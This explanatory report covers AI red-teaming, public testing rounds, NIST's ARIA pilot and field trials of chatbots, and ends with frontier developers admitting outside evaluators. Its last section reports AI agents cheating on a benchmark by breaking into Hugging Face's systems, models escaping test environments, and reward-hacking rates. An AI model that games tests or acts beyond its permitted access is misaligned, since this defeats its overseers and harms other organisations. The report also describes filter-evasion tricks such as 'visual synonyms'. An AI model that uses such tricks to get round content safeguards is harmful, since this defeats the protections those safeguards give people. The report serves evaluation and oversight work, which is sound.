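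The clinic pays the claimants. Public events often offer prizes or experience instead, which may suit a student who hopes to work in AI but not someone who loses a day's wages. The same people can also be asked repeatedly to work unpaid. Caroline Sinders, a researcher and artist, told Singh and colleagues that civil society groups, especially those working on online gender-based violence, are often asked to test these systems. The researchers gave their interviewees gift cards worth $25 for each half hour. At that rate, 12 hours' work from each of the 40 claimants would cost $24,000. The specialists would add considerably to the cost, but several cities buying the same chatbot could share it.

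The team gets the chatbot three months before launch, with the instructions and filters that the public version will use and a set of records for fictional claimants. The team can also read the contract, the plan for the telephone line and past complaints about the service, and can interview staff. The vendor may be unable to provide the underlying model's weights or training data because another company owns them. If so, the clinic's report should say which questions the team couldn't investigate.

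During the exercise, some members build the best case for hiring more caseworkers instead of buying a chatbot. Others hold a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that a year after launch, 800 people have lost their rent support, and work out how it happened. They then act out a whole claim with a mistake planted in the chatbot's advice, to see whether anyone catches it. The rest type questions into the chatbot, mostly ones that claimants ask every day, along with a few attacks.

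The team agrees on some failures in advance, such as revealing a stranger's record or misstating a rule, and the caseworkers supply the correct answers. Other failures can be disputed. A claimant may find it humiliating when the chatbot asks who sleeps in her home, while a fraud investigator considers the question necessary. The clinic records both views, and the city council settles the matter in public. Testers can also report problems that don't fit any category.

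The findings then go to whoever has the power to act on them:

| Invented finding | Method that exposed it | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot shows one claimant another's record | Vulnerability probe | The vendor |
| It gives the wrong savings limit when asked in Spanish | Vulnerability probe | The vendor, with caseworkers checking the correction |
| A claimant who gets bad advice can't reach a caseworker | Simulation | The head of the benefits office, who controls the telephone line |
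| More caseworkers would help more people for the same money | Alternative analysis | The city council, which can cancel the purchase |

Prompting alone would have produced only the two findings about the chatbot's replies. Before the exercise, the city also promised in writing that each person responsible would reply publicly within 30 days and that nobody would launch the chatbot until the leak was fixed. Without that promise, the claimants could only advise the city. Singh and colleagues want companies to follow through on findings but don't propose a binding commitment like this.

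One objection is that ordinary people mostly find shallow problems. Anthropic has observed that community red-teaming tends to identify general types of harm rather than clarify the threats in high-risk areas. The 40 claimants might well miss a serious security hole, which is why the team includes specialists. But a benefits office needs breadth, because most of its chatbot's mistakes will come from plain questions. A large group of volunteers would be a poor choice for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

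Broad participation can also expose problems that specialists would be unlikely to look for. In 2023, a public challenge called Adversarial Nibbler asked people to find harmless-looking prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. Participants found that prompts containing "full body", "beach" and "ocean" could produce nude images, even though someone planning a holiday brochure might use those words innocently.

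### Money, early access and legal protection

The city in the example can insist on access because it is the customer. People who are neither customers nor contractors are in a weaker position to test a company's model, and several things would have to change for them.

One requirement for red-teaming in the public interest is funding from someone other than the developers. Foundations already support research on the subject, including Singh and colleagues' own. But foundations can change their priorities from year to year, so repeated tests of a widely used system would probably need steadier public funding.

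Testers also need access early enough to make a difference. Peter, an auditor, said that training a large language model costs millions of dollars, so red-team findings may lead a company to adjust a model but won't justify training it again. Philip, the academic expert on AI policy, therefore argued that OpenAI shouldn't start training GPT-5 until it had dealt appropriately with what red-teamers found in GPT-4. Outsiders could discuss a model's purpose and training data before training begins, though a developer could fairly object that an unfinished model changes too fast for tests of its individual replies to stay valid.

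Legal protection matters most to people who test without permission. A safe harbor is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow certain rules. When Singh and colleagues were writing, US law gave such researchers no protection. A company could suspend their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of service. In March 2024 a group of AI researchers publicly asked OpenAI, Meta and other companies to allow independent research. A company can offer a safe harbor voluntarily, but it can also withdraw it, so a law would be more dependable.

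The rules need to cover how a test is conducted as well as the tester's motives. A television station in St. Louis, Missouri, once tested security at local schools without adequate precautions, causing a lockdown and panic. An AI researcher testing a live benefits system could similarly corrupt a real claim. A sensible safe harbor would require testers to use invented records wherever possible and to stop once they had enough evidence.

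Testers who find a flaw then have to decide whom to tell. In coordinated disclosure, an established practice in software security, they tell the system's owner privately and allow time for a fix before making the flaw public. Singh and colleagues think a similar process could work for high-risk AI flaws. They think it could also help people deliberate over contested ones, because a developer and a tester would have to discuss whether the behavior is a flaw.

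This process suits AI flaws less well than software bugs, because a developer may still have no complete fix when the waiting period ends. Publishing an unfixed way to extract dangerous information could help criminals. But revealing that a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for a benefit claim would not help them, and each week of delay may cost someone money. The waiting period should therefore be much shorter, perhaps a day or two, when a public warning would help users protect themselves.

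Singh and colleagues name no developer that had adopted a safe harbor or coordinated disclosure for AI flaws of this kind, though some may have. OpenAI had gone some way toward wider access, announcing a network of outside red-teamers in September 2023. Data & Society notes that Lama Ahmad, who spoke on its panel about the proposal, also led a researcher access program and public input projects at OpenAI. These bring in outside knowledge, but OpenAI runs them and can decide whom to admit. Developers also commonly publish system cards, which describe a system's known faults. In one, OpenAI disclosed that its image generator DALL·E tends to produce stereotyped pictures. That warns users but doesn't give outsiders any right to test.

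### The public rounds of late 2024

More recent exercises have tried to make public red-teaming a regular service that governments can organize. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe three that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with public bodies:

| | ARIA pilot | CAMLIS | Singapore challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September and October 2024 | October 24–26, 2024 | Last months of 2024 |
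| Public partner | The US standards institute NIST | A US government body that the paper doesn't name | Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority |
| Testers | 457 people enrolled, all adults living in the United States | Two teams chosen from the pilot's 30 highest scorers | Participants across nine countries and languages |
| What they tested | Three language models | Office software from four model owners | Language models, for bias across languages and cultures |

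The ARIA pilot took place online and gave each model an everyday role. Testers tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser get its facts wrong or plan nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. Spoilers are a trivial harm, but they are useful for practice because everyone can recognize them. These tasks were closer to real products than a bare chat window, though the testers still had to attack the systems.

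Selecting the CAMLIS teams from the pilot was a clever answer to the objection about depth. Anyone eligible could enter the pilot, and about one in 15 of those who enrolled reached the pool for the second round, a more intensive event at an information security conference. But selecting by score favors people who are good at breaking models, so someone who claims benefits and could recognize bad advice about them might never reach the second round.

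At CAMLIS, the organizers also asked the testers to judge the list of risks they were using, which came from NIST's guidance on generative AI. Besides finding failures, participants therefore had some say over what counts as one. The Singapore challenge went further in adapting tests to local conditions, because an insult or stereotype in one culture may mean nothing in another. Its results provided data for new benchmarks, and Kennedy and colleagues report that Singapore's government is pursuing the areas the challenge identified for further work.

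Such rounds could also help small companies that build products on someone else's model and can't afford a red team. But the four owners at CAMLIS had applied to take part, and a company that expects bad results can stay away. The secrecy about the government partner is also awkward, because the public can't hold an agency responsible for the response to a test without knowing which agency is behind it.

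Kennedy and colleagues believe that most countries or regions developing AI could adopt this model. They may be right, but they don't publish the costs or the number of flaws that testers found or owners fixed. Several of the authors work for the organizations that ran the events. Their account is good evidence that public bodies can recruit testers across a country or region, but not that anyone was safer afterwards.

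### A reasonable expectation of safety

No form of red-teaming settles how safe a system should be. Singh and colleagues suggest that the public debate this question using the idea of a "reasonable expectation of safety", adapted from the reasonable expectation of privacy. When an AI system has harmed a person, they would ask whether she showed that she expected to be safe, for instance by using the system as its usage policy allowed, and whether the public in a democratic society would recognize her expectation as reasonable.

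Their example is a Canadian case. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked flights with Air Canada after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, and the airline refused him the partial refund. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline had argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

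Moffatt hadn't tried to trick the chatbot, and nobody needed a theory of AI to see that he had a right to rely on it. Singh and colleagues want developers to collect experiences like his and use them both to compensate people and to build new systems. The city in the earlier example could do this by turning each upheld complaint about its old service into a test for the new chatbot.

One weakness of this idea is that companies can influence both answers. A developer writes its own usage policy, so it could forbid people to rely on a chatbot for legal or medical advice while knowing that millions do. Constant warnings that AI makes mistakes might also lower the standard the public considers reasonable, until people blamed a claimant for trusting a wrong answer about rent support. A public debate could set a firmer standard if it started from what people use a system for and what they lose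 when it fails, and treated the company's disclaimer as only one piece of evidence.

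## How would a system be evaluated where it is used?

A red team can discover before launch that a claimant who gets bad advice has nobody to call. Evaluators can count how many claimants get bad advice, and find out whether they lose money, only after launch. They then have to do sociotechnical evaluation, which means studying who uses the system, what for, under which institution's rules, and what happens to those people afterwards. David, the academic auditor in Singh and colleagues' interviews, wanted both imaginative testing before release and empirical study of real users after it. Most of the working methods for studying systems after release come from outside Data & Society.

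### What the 2024 brief recommends

Oduro and Kneese addressed their brief to the US federal government, though they think the advice applies to other governments too. They make three recommendations:

1. Agencies should hire experts in the humanities and social sciences, without requiring them to have technical skills as well.
2. Agencies that buy AI should require vendors to show that they have done a sociotechnical evaluation.
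3. Such experts should help write all guidelines and standards for assessing AI.

The second would probably change the most, because a vendor that wants a contract has a reason to comply. But the brief sets no minimum for an acceptable evaluation, so a vendor could interview six friendly customers and call that an evaluation. Singh saw the same weakness in vague requirements for red-teaming.

The brief's best evidence comes from large housing audits that predate generative AI. With support from the US housing department, researchers and community organizations found discrimination against Black buyers and tenants. Usually, a Black tester and a white tester with similar finances ask about the same home, and the researchers compare how the landlord treats them. This measures the landlord's behavior, which prompting his software could not reveal. Oduro and Kneese want similar methods for the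 algorithms that now help approve tenants. They also mention audits in which members of the public donate their data so researchers can check it for discrimination.

They also write that early research shows significantly better outcomes when developers use sociotechnical approaches, but this claim has much weaker support. They cite a handbook chapter on ethical analysis, a book on racism in search engines and a book on the surveillance of truckers. These works may offer good reasons to study technology in its setting, but none compares systems built with and without such methods.

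The brief also covers algorithmic impact assessments, and cites *Assembling Accountability* (2021), an earlier report on the subject by Emanuel Moss, Ranjit Singh, Jacob Metcalf and others. Oduro and Kneese want assessors to consult marginalized communities, identify preventable harms, and record in a standard form which systems are in use and what they are used for. They warn that developers who audit themselves may document only a narrow set of technical concerns.

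An assessment can also force an agency to justify using AI at all. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to document an AI system's purpose and expected benefit, using figures such as cost or waiting time where possible. If an agency couldn't quantify the benefit, it had to explain why AI suited the task better than the alternatives. Under a similar rule, the city in the earlier example would have to compare its benefits chatbot with hiring more caseworkers.

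However, an assessment written before launch is mostly prediction. If the city predicts that the chatbot will cut waiting times without causing more wrong payments, somebody has to check both after six months.

### Three layers of evidence

Oduro and Kneese point to a framework from Google DeepMind that organizes such checks. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide evaluation into three layers, each of which takes in more of the setting. For the city's chatbot, the layers might look like this:

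| Layer | What evaluators study | Example | Possible method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system and its parts | Does the chatbot state the savings limit correctly? | Benchmark, red-teaming |
| Human interaction | People using the system | Do claimants understand the answer and fill in the form correctly? | Experiment, user research, monitoring of real use |
| Systemic impact | The institution, economy or society around it | Do fewer eligible people in the city receive benefits? | Pilot study, impact assessment, forecast |

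The idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers who worked with hazardous materials in tightly controlled plants could examine each component and add up the results. That approach fails when people and software can interact in many ways, because their combination can cause an accident even when every component works. Weidinger and colleagues therefore treat a capability score as an early sign of possible harm, and use the other layers to learn whether the harm occurs.

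The layers overlap, and evaluators can work on all of them at once. Red-teaming, for example, usually belongs to the first layer, but researchers can also learn something about the second by recording how hard it was for a tester to get dangerous information.

Weidinger and colleagues then collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 10, 2023. Most tested capability, and few examined human interaction or systemic impact. About three-quarters covered only text. Evaluations were narrow even on topics where there were many of them. Of the 83 on the unfair portrayal of social groups, 17% examined the link between gender and occupation, and these treated gender as binary.

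The survey is three years old and probably missed some work, as its authors acknowledge. But the same gap appears in *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*. Of the 138 uses by patients and the public in that review, 96 involved looking for health information. Most researchers judged the chatbot's answers or asked people what they thought of them, and few observed what people did.

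### Should I see a doctor?

A randomized trial from Berlin shows how much the second layer can add. For *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited 600 people in Germany with no professional medical training. Each read one of 27 symptom descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency treatment, a doctor's appointment and self-care at home, then chose again after seeing randomly assigned advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app.

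Earlier tests of the technology on its own suggested that both would help. Ada got 19 of the 27 cases right, or 70%. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) found that language models scored between 57.8% and 76.0% across published studies, while people without help scored between 47.3% and 62.4%. Patients did not type in their own symptoms in any of the language-model studies.

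The trial gave these results:

| | Ada (301 people) | ChatGPT (299 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices before and after advice | 53.2% → 64.5% | 54.8% → 54.2% |
| Emergencies recognized | 63.6% → 81.8% | 68.2% → 90.9% |
| Home-care cases recognized | 13.1% → 36.9% | 16.3% → 8.1% |
| People who switched to more urgent care | 32 | 39 |
| People who switched to less urgent care | 48 | 11 |

Ada's users made better decisions than before, though they still did worse than Ada alone. ChatGPT's advice made no difference to the overall score, but people seemed to recognize more emergencies and fewer problems that they could treat at home. The decline in recognizing home-treatable problems was statistically significant, but the improvement on emergencies may be due to chance, because the percentages would correspond to only 15 correct answers out of 22 before the advice and 20 after.

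The last two rows give a hint of the third layer. For every 1,000 people like those in the trial, ChatGPT would move about 130 toward more urgent care and 37 toward less, a net shift of 94 toward more urgent care. Ada would produce a net shift of 53 toward less urgent care. If real patients behaved this way, ChatGPT would make doctors' waiting rooms more crowded and Ada would make them less so. A test of the tools' medical knowledge would not show either effect.

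Interviews with another 24 people helped explain the numbers. One participant had been fairly sure a case wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the most serious possible causes first. Others felt overwhelmed by the information and decided to leave the matter to a doctor. A developer could address these problems, for instance by listing likely causes before rare ones, and then repeat the trial.

The trial has several weaknesses. No group made its second choice without advice, so some people might have changed their minds anyway. This matters less for comparing the two tools, since second thoughts should be about equally common in both groups. Participants read about someone else's symptoms, and they saw a finished page of advice instead of having a conversation. The paper's breakdown of who followed good and bad advice is also inconsistent with its totals. The breakdown includes 170 people who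 started out wrong and got correct advice from Ada, but only about 141 people in the Ada group can have started out wrong, so the overall figures are safer to rely on. Those figures describe ChatGPT as it was in March 2024, and a newer model might do better or worse.

### One task, tested three ways

Researchers can also test the same application in several ways and compare the results. NIST set out to do this in its program Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing: model testing to confirm what an application can do, red-teaming to stress it, and field testing to see how people engage with it in regular use.

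According to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The tasks were the television guide, meal planner and travel adviser that testers attacked in the public round of 2024. Model testing used a few scripted questions, such as how to make hamburgers for someone with a nut allergy. Field testers were not told to cause trouble. They planned a meal they might want, chatted until they had what they needed, and then answered questions, including how likely they were to cook it.

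Assessors marked up 508 conversations. The pilot's full report, NIST (2025), gives example scores for three applications, from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk that the application doesn't do its job properly:

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: travel adviser | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B: television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
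| C: meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, because each had a different task. Within each application, though, the three levels of testing gave different results, so running only one type of test would have left a different impression. The travel adviser looked nearly faultless on the scripted questions, while the meal planner looked worst on them. The television guide did worst with people who were just trying to use it.

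In all three examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three levels. This is cautious, because a good result on one test can't cancel a bad result on another. But it means the meal planner's overall score comes entirely from eight scripted questions, one of which asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". A business that wants to know how its customers would fare should look at the field-testing score instead.

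The field-testing scores combine the views of assessors and users. Users reported less risk than assessors did (1.67 against 3.06 for the travel adviser, and 2.03 against 3.56 for the meal planner), possibly because they didn't notice some of the mistakes. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people respond to medical advice from a chatbot, participants often but not always spotted inaccurate advice, and disclaimers helped only modestly. Asking users whether they are satisfied is therefore a poor substitute for checking what happened to them.

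In 111 of 741 judgments, or 15%, even trained assessors couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules. In a smaller, calibrated set of judgments, they found a violation in 49 of 267, or 18%. NIST counted attacks and ordinary conversations together, so the 18% isn't a failure rate for ordinary use.

The pilot tested the method more than the applications, and NIST is still working on how to express the uncertainty in the scores. The tasks also used spoilers as stand-ins for private or dangerous information. The pilot's scores can't be used to determine whether an application that withholds the ending of a television series will also protect a medical record, which is a question of construct validity. NIST doesn't use ARIA to certify products, as GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* explains.

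The public has also not seen everything the program produced. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day ARIA red-teaming event in Virginia where about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems, and reports that the government never published the results. The event was probably the CAMLIS round, whose government partner Kennedy and colleagues didn't name. Unpublished results may still help the agencies and companies involved, but a hospital or a city can't use them to choose a product.

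### Effects that take weeks to appear

ARIA's pilot used a questionnaire to record whether people meant to cook the meal, but didn't check whether they cooked it. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that AI evaluation needs to follow what happens after people use a system. They separate first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate, from second-order effects, which are the longer-term results of people using AI. A benchmark can measure first-order effects, but second-order effects, such as a change in how a student learns or how a caseworker makes decisions, appear only with use.

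The critique proposes a more demanding form of field testing. Hundreds or thousands of people would use a system repeatedly over days or weeks in a protected environment. Researchers would randomly assign each person a version of the system, and neither researchers nor participants would know more than necessary about the comparison. Researchers would record what people did as well as how the system replied, under the usual rules for research on human subjects. Red-teaming would run alongside the field tests, which would show how often the failures found by red-teamers came up in regular use.

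Before any of this, evaluators and the people affected would agree on what the system should improve and what would probably happen without it. If 8% of claimants make a mistake on their forms with the chatbot's help, that is an improvement if 15% did before, but not if only 4% did.

This position paper reports no new experiment, and five of its authors also helped write NIST's plan for ARIA, so they are partly defending their own approach. The authors openly acknowledge difficulties, including that feedback from thousands of people doesn't automatically reveal what AI is doing to democracy or the workforce.

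Emotional support is one use that calls for this kind of study, and Data & Society's researchers studied it in 2025. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight*. Many may not have planned to. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) quotes the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei, who thinks people "drift" into such conversations because they already use the chatbot for everything else. A developer that tested its product only for homework and email would miss this use.

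It is also very hard to find out whether the chatbot helps. People in distress are more likely to look for support, so a survey might find that heavy users are lonelier than other people even if the chatbot makes them less lonely. Interviews can show how a person came to depend on a chatbot and what she stopped doing as a result, but she can't know how she would have felt without it.

A randomized trial could separate the two explanations, but researchers can't ethically send a suicidal teenager to a chatbot to see what happens. They could instead compare two designs that both seem reasonable, such as a chatbot that suggests calling a friend after 30 minutes and one that suggests it after an hour. That would show which design is better, but not whether either is better than no chatbot.

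Privacy makes the problem worse, because the most informative records are also the most personal. Taking the name off a conversation about a divorce or an illness may not hide who wrote it. People can donate their conversations, but those who agree may have less to hide than those who refuse. Developers already hold the records and can study them on a large scale, while outsiders depend on what developers choose to share. One compromise would be to have an independent body analyze the records where they are stored and publish only the totals.

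### Is it worth the money and the wait?

Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that people commonly see work on context as slow and expensive compared with benchmarking. Some of it is, since an ethnographer may spend months in a welfare office, and a field test with thousands of people needs staff, software and an ethics review.

But the Berlin trial shows that a useful study can be cheap. Participants received €0.53 each for about four minutes' work, plus €0.06 for a correct final answer, so paying 600 people cost at most about €354. The researchers' time and the recruitment company's fees would have added to this, but a company that trains language models could afford many such trials.

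Delay is a more serious objection. The Berlin team collected its data in three days in March 2024 and published in January 2025. NIST published its report on the ARIA pilot about a year after the testing. By then a developer may have replaced the model. Much of this delay comes from academic publishing, and a developer or regulator could avoid it by setting the procedure in advance and repeating it with each major version. That works for a four-minute decision about symptoms, but an effect that takes a year to develop would still take at least a year to observe.

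Results may also apply only to the place where researchers got them. Germans choosing between a family doctor and an emergency room have different options from Americans who worry about the bill. *More than Decision Support* (2026) studied how patients use language models over time by recruiting 25 people in China, all of whom had used such models before and rated their familiarity with AI fairly highly. The study can show a good deal about how such people use AI between appointments, but less about how an 80-year-old who has never used a chatbot would.

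Tests of the technology alone, without users, don't produce a score that applies everywhere either. In Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel's review, the symptom checker Symptomate scored from 11.5% to 77.8% depending on the study.

In *Testing LLMs in a sandbox isn't responsible*, a Brown University center argues for evaluations that communities help to design, but concedes that the methods "might not scale or generalize". That isn't a problem for a city that only wants to know about its own claimants, but a developer with hundreds of millions of users would have to choose a range of settings and look for results that hold across most of them.

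### What a staged release can and can't repair

The hardest objection, which David's proposal also faces, is that some users may be harmed before anybody has measured the harm. A staged release limits how many users this affects, because the developer or institution starts with a small group, studies what happens, and expands only if the results are good enough.

Suppose the city has 10,000 new claimants and gives a random half of them the chatbot. All 10,000 can still telephone a caseworker. After three months, 90% of those without the chatbot have received the correct amount, compared with 87% of those with it. The standard error of the difference is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 5,000 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 5,000), or about 0.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 1.2 points either way. The three-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and because the groups were chosen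 at random, the city can attribute the difference to the chatbot.

Because of the trial, about 150 people would have gone without the correct payment. That is a real harm, and the city should find them and pay them what it owes. But if the city had given the chatbot to all 10,000, about 300 would have gone without it, and the city would have had no comparison group to help it find out why.

A trial of this size is much worse at finding rare harms. If the chatbot causes a disaster for one user in 10,000, a pilot with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of including even one case (1 − 0.9999^1000). Proving that the chatbot is responsible takes far more people, because some disasters would happen anyway. Suppose the rate is one in 10,000 without the chatbot and two in 10,000 with it. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 7.84 × (0.0001 + 0.0002)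 / 0.0001², or 235,000 people in each group. For dangers like this, the city would do better to rely on red-teaming beforehand and a quick way to report problems afterwards.

A trial can miss other harms no matter how many people take part. A three-month pilot will miss a dependence that takes a year to form. Weidinger and colleagues note that some effects, such as those of algorithmic monoculture, may appear only when a system is very widely used. A developer also can't release a model's weights in stages, since anyone can copy them on the first day.

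The city must also test the change it plans to make. In the trial, claimants who got a confusing answer could still phone, and some did, which may have kept the error rate down. A good result would therefore support adding a chatbot to the existing service, but not closing the telephone line. Closing the line needs its own stage, with the staff still in place so that the city can reopen it within a day.

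The council should decide before the trial starts which result would stop the rollout, because once the city has canceled the lease on its call center, officials will have a strong reason to explain away a three-point gap.

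## How have frontier developers responded?

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently begun letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, with far more access than most red-teamers have had. The immediate causes were security incidents and political pressure, not Data & Society's publications. The new evaluators look mainly for models that deceive people or escape control, and much less for the everyday harms that most worry the institute's researchers.

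### A shared platform in 2025

One developer, OpenAI, discussed the institute's report in public. Lama Ahmad, who then led OpenAI's red-teaming and its outside assessments, joined the panel that became Data & Society's *[Databite No. 161] Red Teaming Generative AI Harm* (2025), which Blili-Hamelin moderated. According to Data & Society's program notes, Ahmad spoke first, for about seven minutes, under the heading "The Value of Human Red-Teaming", and Tarleton Gillespie of Microsoft Research followed with the history of content moderation.

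In a separate talk for the OpenAI Forum, Ahmad said that automated red-teaming is important but that people are still essential for finding subtle risks. She mentioned "visual synonyms", which users can use to get around content restrictions. For instance, someone refused a picture of blood might ask for a puddle of red liquid instead. A person would notice this at once, but a program that checks requests for forbidden words would miss it.

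Like Ahmad, Singh and colleagues value human testers, but they also want outsiders to help decide what counts as a fault. A company can agree with Ahmad and still make all those decisions itself.

A manager's appearance on a panel doesn't commit her company to anything, and Gillespie studies content moderation and doesn't speak for Microsoft's products. OpenAI didn't mention Data & Society in the long account of its outside testing that it published eight months later. Where OpenAI's practice has moved closer to the institute's position, the two may have reached similar conclusions independently.

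### More kinds of testing, and a narrower meaning for red-teaming

A year after the White House commitments of July 2023, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done. Its article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), reported progress on red-teaming and watermarks but no meaningful gain in transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who reviewed the replies, said it wasn't clear whether the companies would have taken these steps without the commitments.

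By late 2025 OpenAI was using several kinds of outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three:

- Independent laboratories run their own tests of a particular ability, such as hacking.
- Outside reviewers check the methods behind OpenAI's own risk assessments.
- Specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and record their judgments in surveys.

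OpenAI wrote that the specialists who test its models supply "real-world context that static evaluations alone may not capture". Data & Society's researchers say something similar about benchmarks. In OpenAI's example, biologists and other experts invented their own biological scenarios and tried them on a model that would answer any request, however harmful. They then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. That is a sensible way to study whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but it doesn't show how a model would work in a setting such as a welfare office.

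OpenAI doesn't call this work red-teaming, a term it reserves for detailed stress tests of a model's safeguards, which also provide data for later evaluations. Singh and colleagues wanted to widen the term, but OpenAI has kept it narrow and uses other names for the rest of the work. The names matter less than whether all the work is done. Each of the three kinds of testing examines either a model or OpenAI's own methods, so none covers what a customer does with the model.

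OpenAI handled one set of findings much as the 2023 brief recommended. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, it deliberately trained them to be dangerous, to estimate the worst that a criminal could do with them. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked reviewers to criticize the method over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. David, the auditor, received no such account of what a company did with his prompts.

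The contracts are more restrictive. Testers sign nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish for confidentiality and accuracy. The contract extracts it has released define confidential information to include the replies of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement itself. So a tester who sees an alarming reply before a launch can't describe it publicly without permission. Singh and colleagues found that fear of such clauses had kept some testers from reporting problems even to the company that hired them. By publishing the extracts, OpenAI has at least let outsiders see what testers agree to.

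OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but assessors who hope for another contract may still have a weaker one.

### What could an outsider check before a release?

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, shows how little an outsider may have to work with. It includes a summary by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of advanced AI. METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

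METR had 10 business days of API access to test the model's capabilities, and it gave the model five tasks. One was a restricted version of a contest in which entrants try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

Success at these tasks, like a high score on GPQA, isn't enough on its own to support the larger claim. A conclusion about the pace of a whole company's research also needs evidence such as how long projects take and where people still have to step in. METR called the evaluation preliminary and said it hadn't tried to verify whether Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its policies or whether the model had particular alignment properties (roughly, whether it pursues the goals its developers intend).

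METR did the work unpaid and wrote the first draft. Anthropic could then edit the text, and METR approved the final version. The system card therefore presents an independent organization's view of one danger, in wording that Anthropic helped choose.

Outsiders need less permission once a model is public. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* relays TechCrunch's account of tests by Gray Swan, a startup that pays for its public assessments itself and keeps control of the conclusions. One test measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap in the scoring instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rates included these:

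| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A single failure in 25 attempts would be 4%, so a rate of 0.8% suggests that Gray Swan ran each scenario several times. Repeated runs of one scenario tend to have similar results, so the sample is effectively smaller than the number of runs. The gap between the first two models could easily change with different scenarios, but the gap between them and the last two is too large to dismiss as an effect of which scenarios were chosen.

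Gray Swan also develops safety tests with Nvidia, which could give it a reason to favor Nvidia's models. Those models were among the worst in the results, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism. Gray Swan's tracker currently has 17 measures, including manipulative design and ideological bias, so it covers more than dangerous capabilities.

### Why did developers let evaluators in?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also got out of test environments and into other organizations' systems.

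Two people from METR and one from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later let them return, for a total of six days. They had so much material to review in that time that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

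On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outsiders "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that AI companies themselves said the science of evaluation was far from able to ensure that their systems always behave as people intend.

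Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how embedded evaluators could observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release, talk to employees, and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. With that access, a team could examine the organization as well as the model, as Singh and colleagues had urged.

By late November, evaluators had reached quite different terms with the two companies:

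| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| First subject | How much AI is speeding up AI research | Whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff, with some exclusions | Selected models, training data and approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
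| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information at OpenAI's request | Own report, with redactions at OpenAI's request and nothing on internal-only models |

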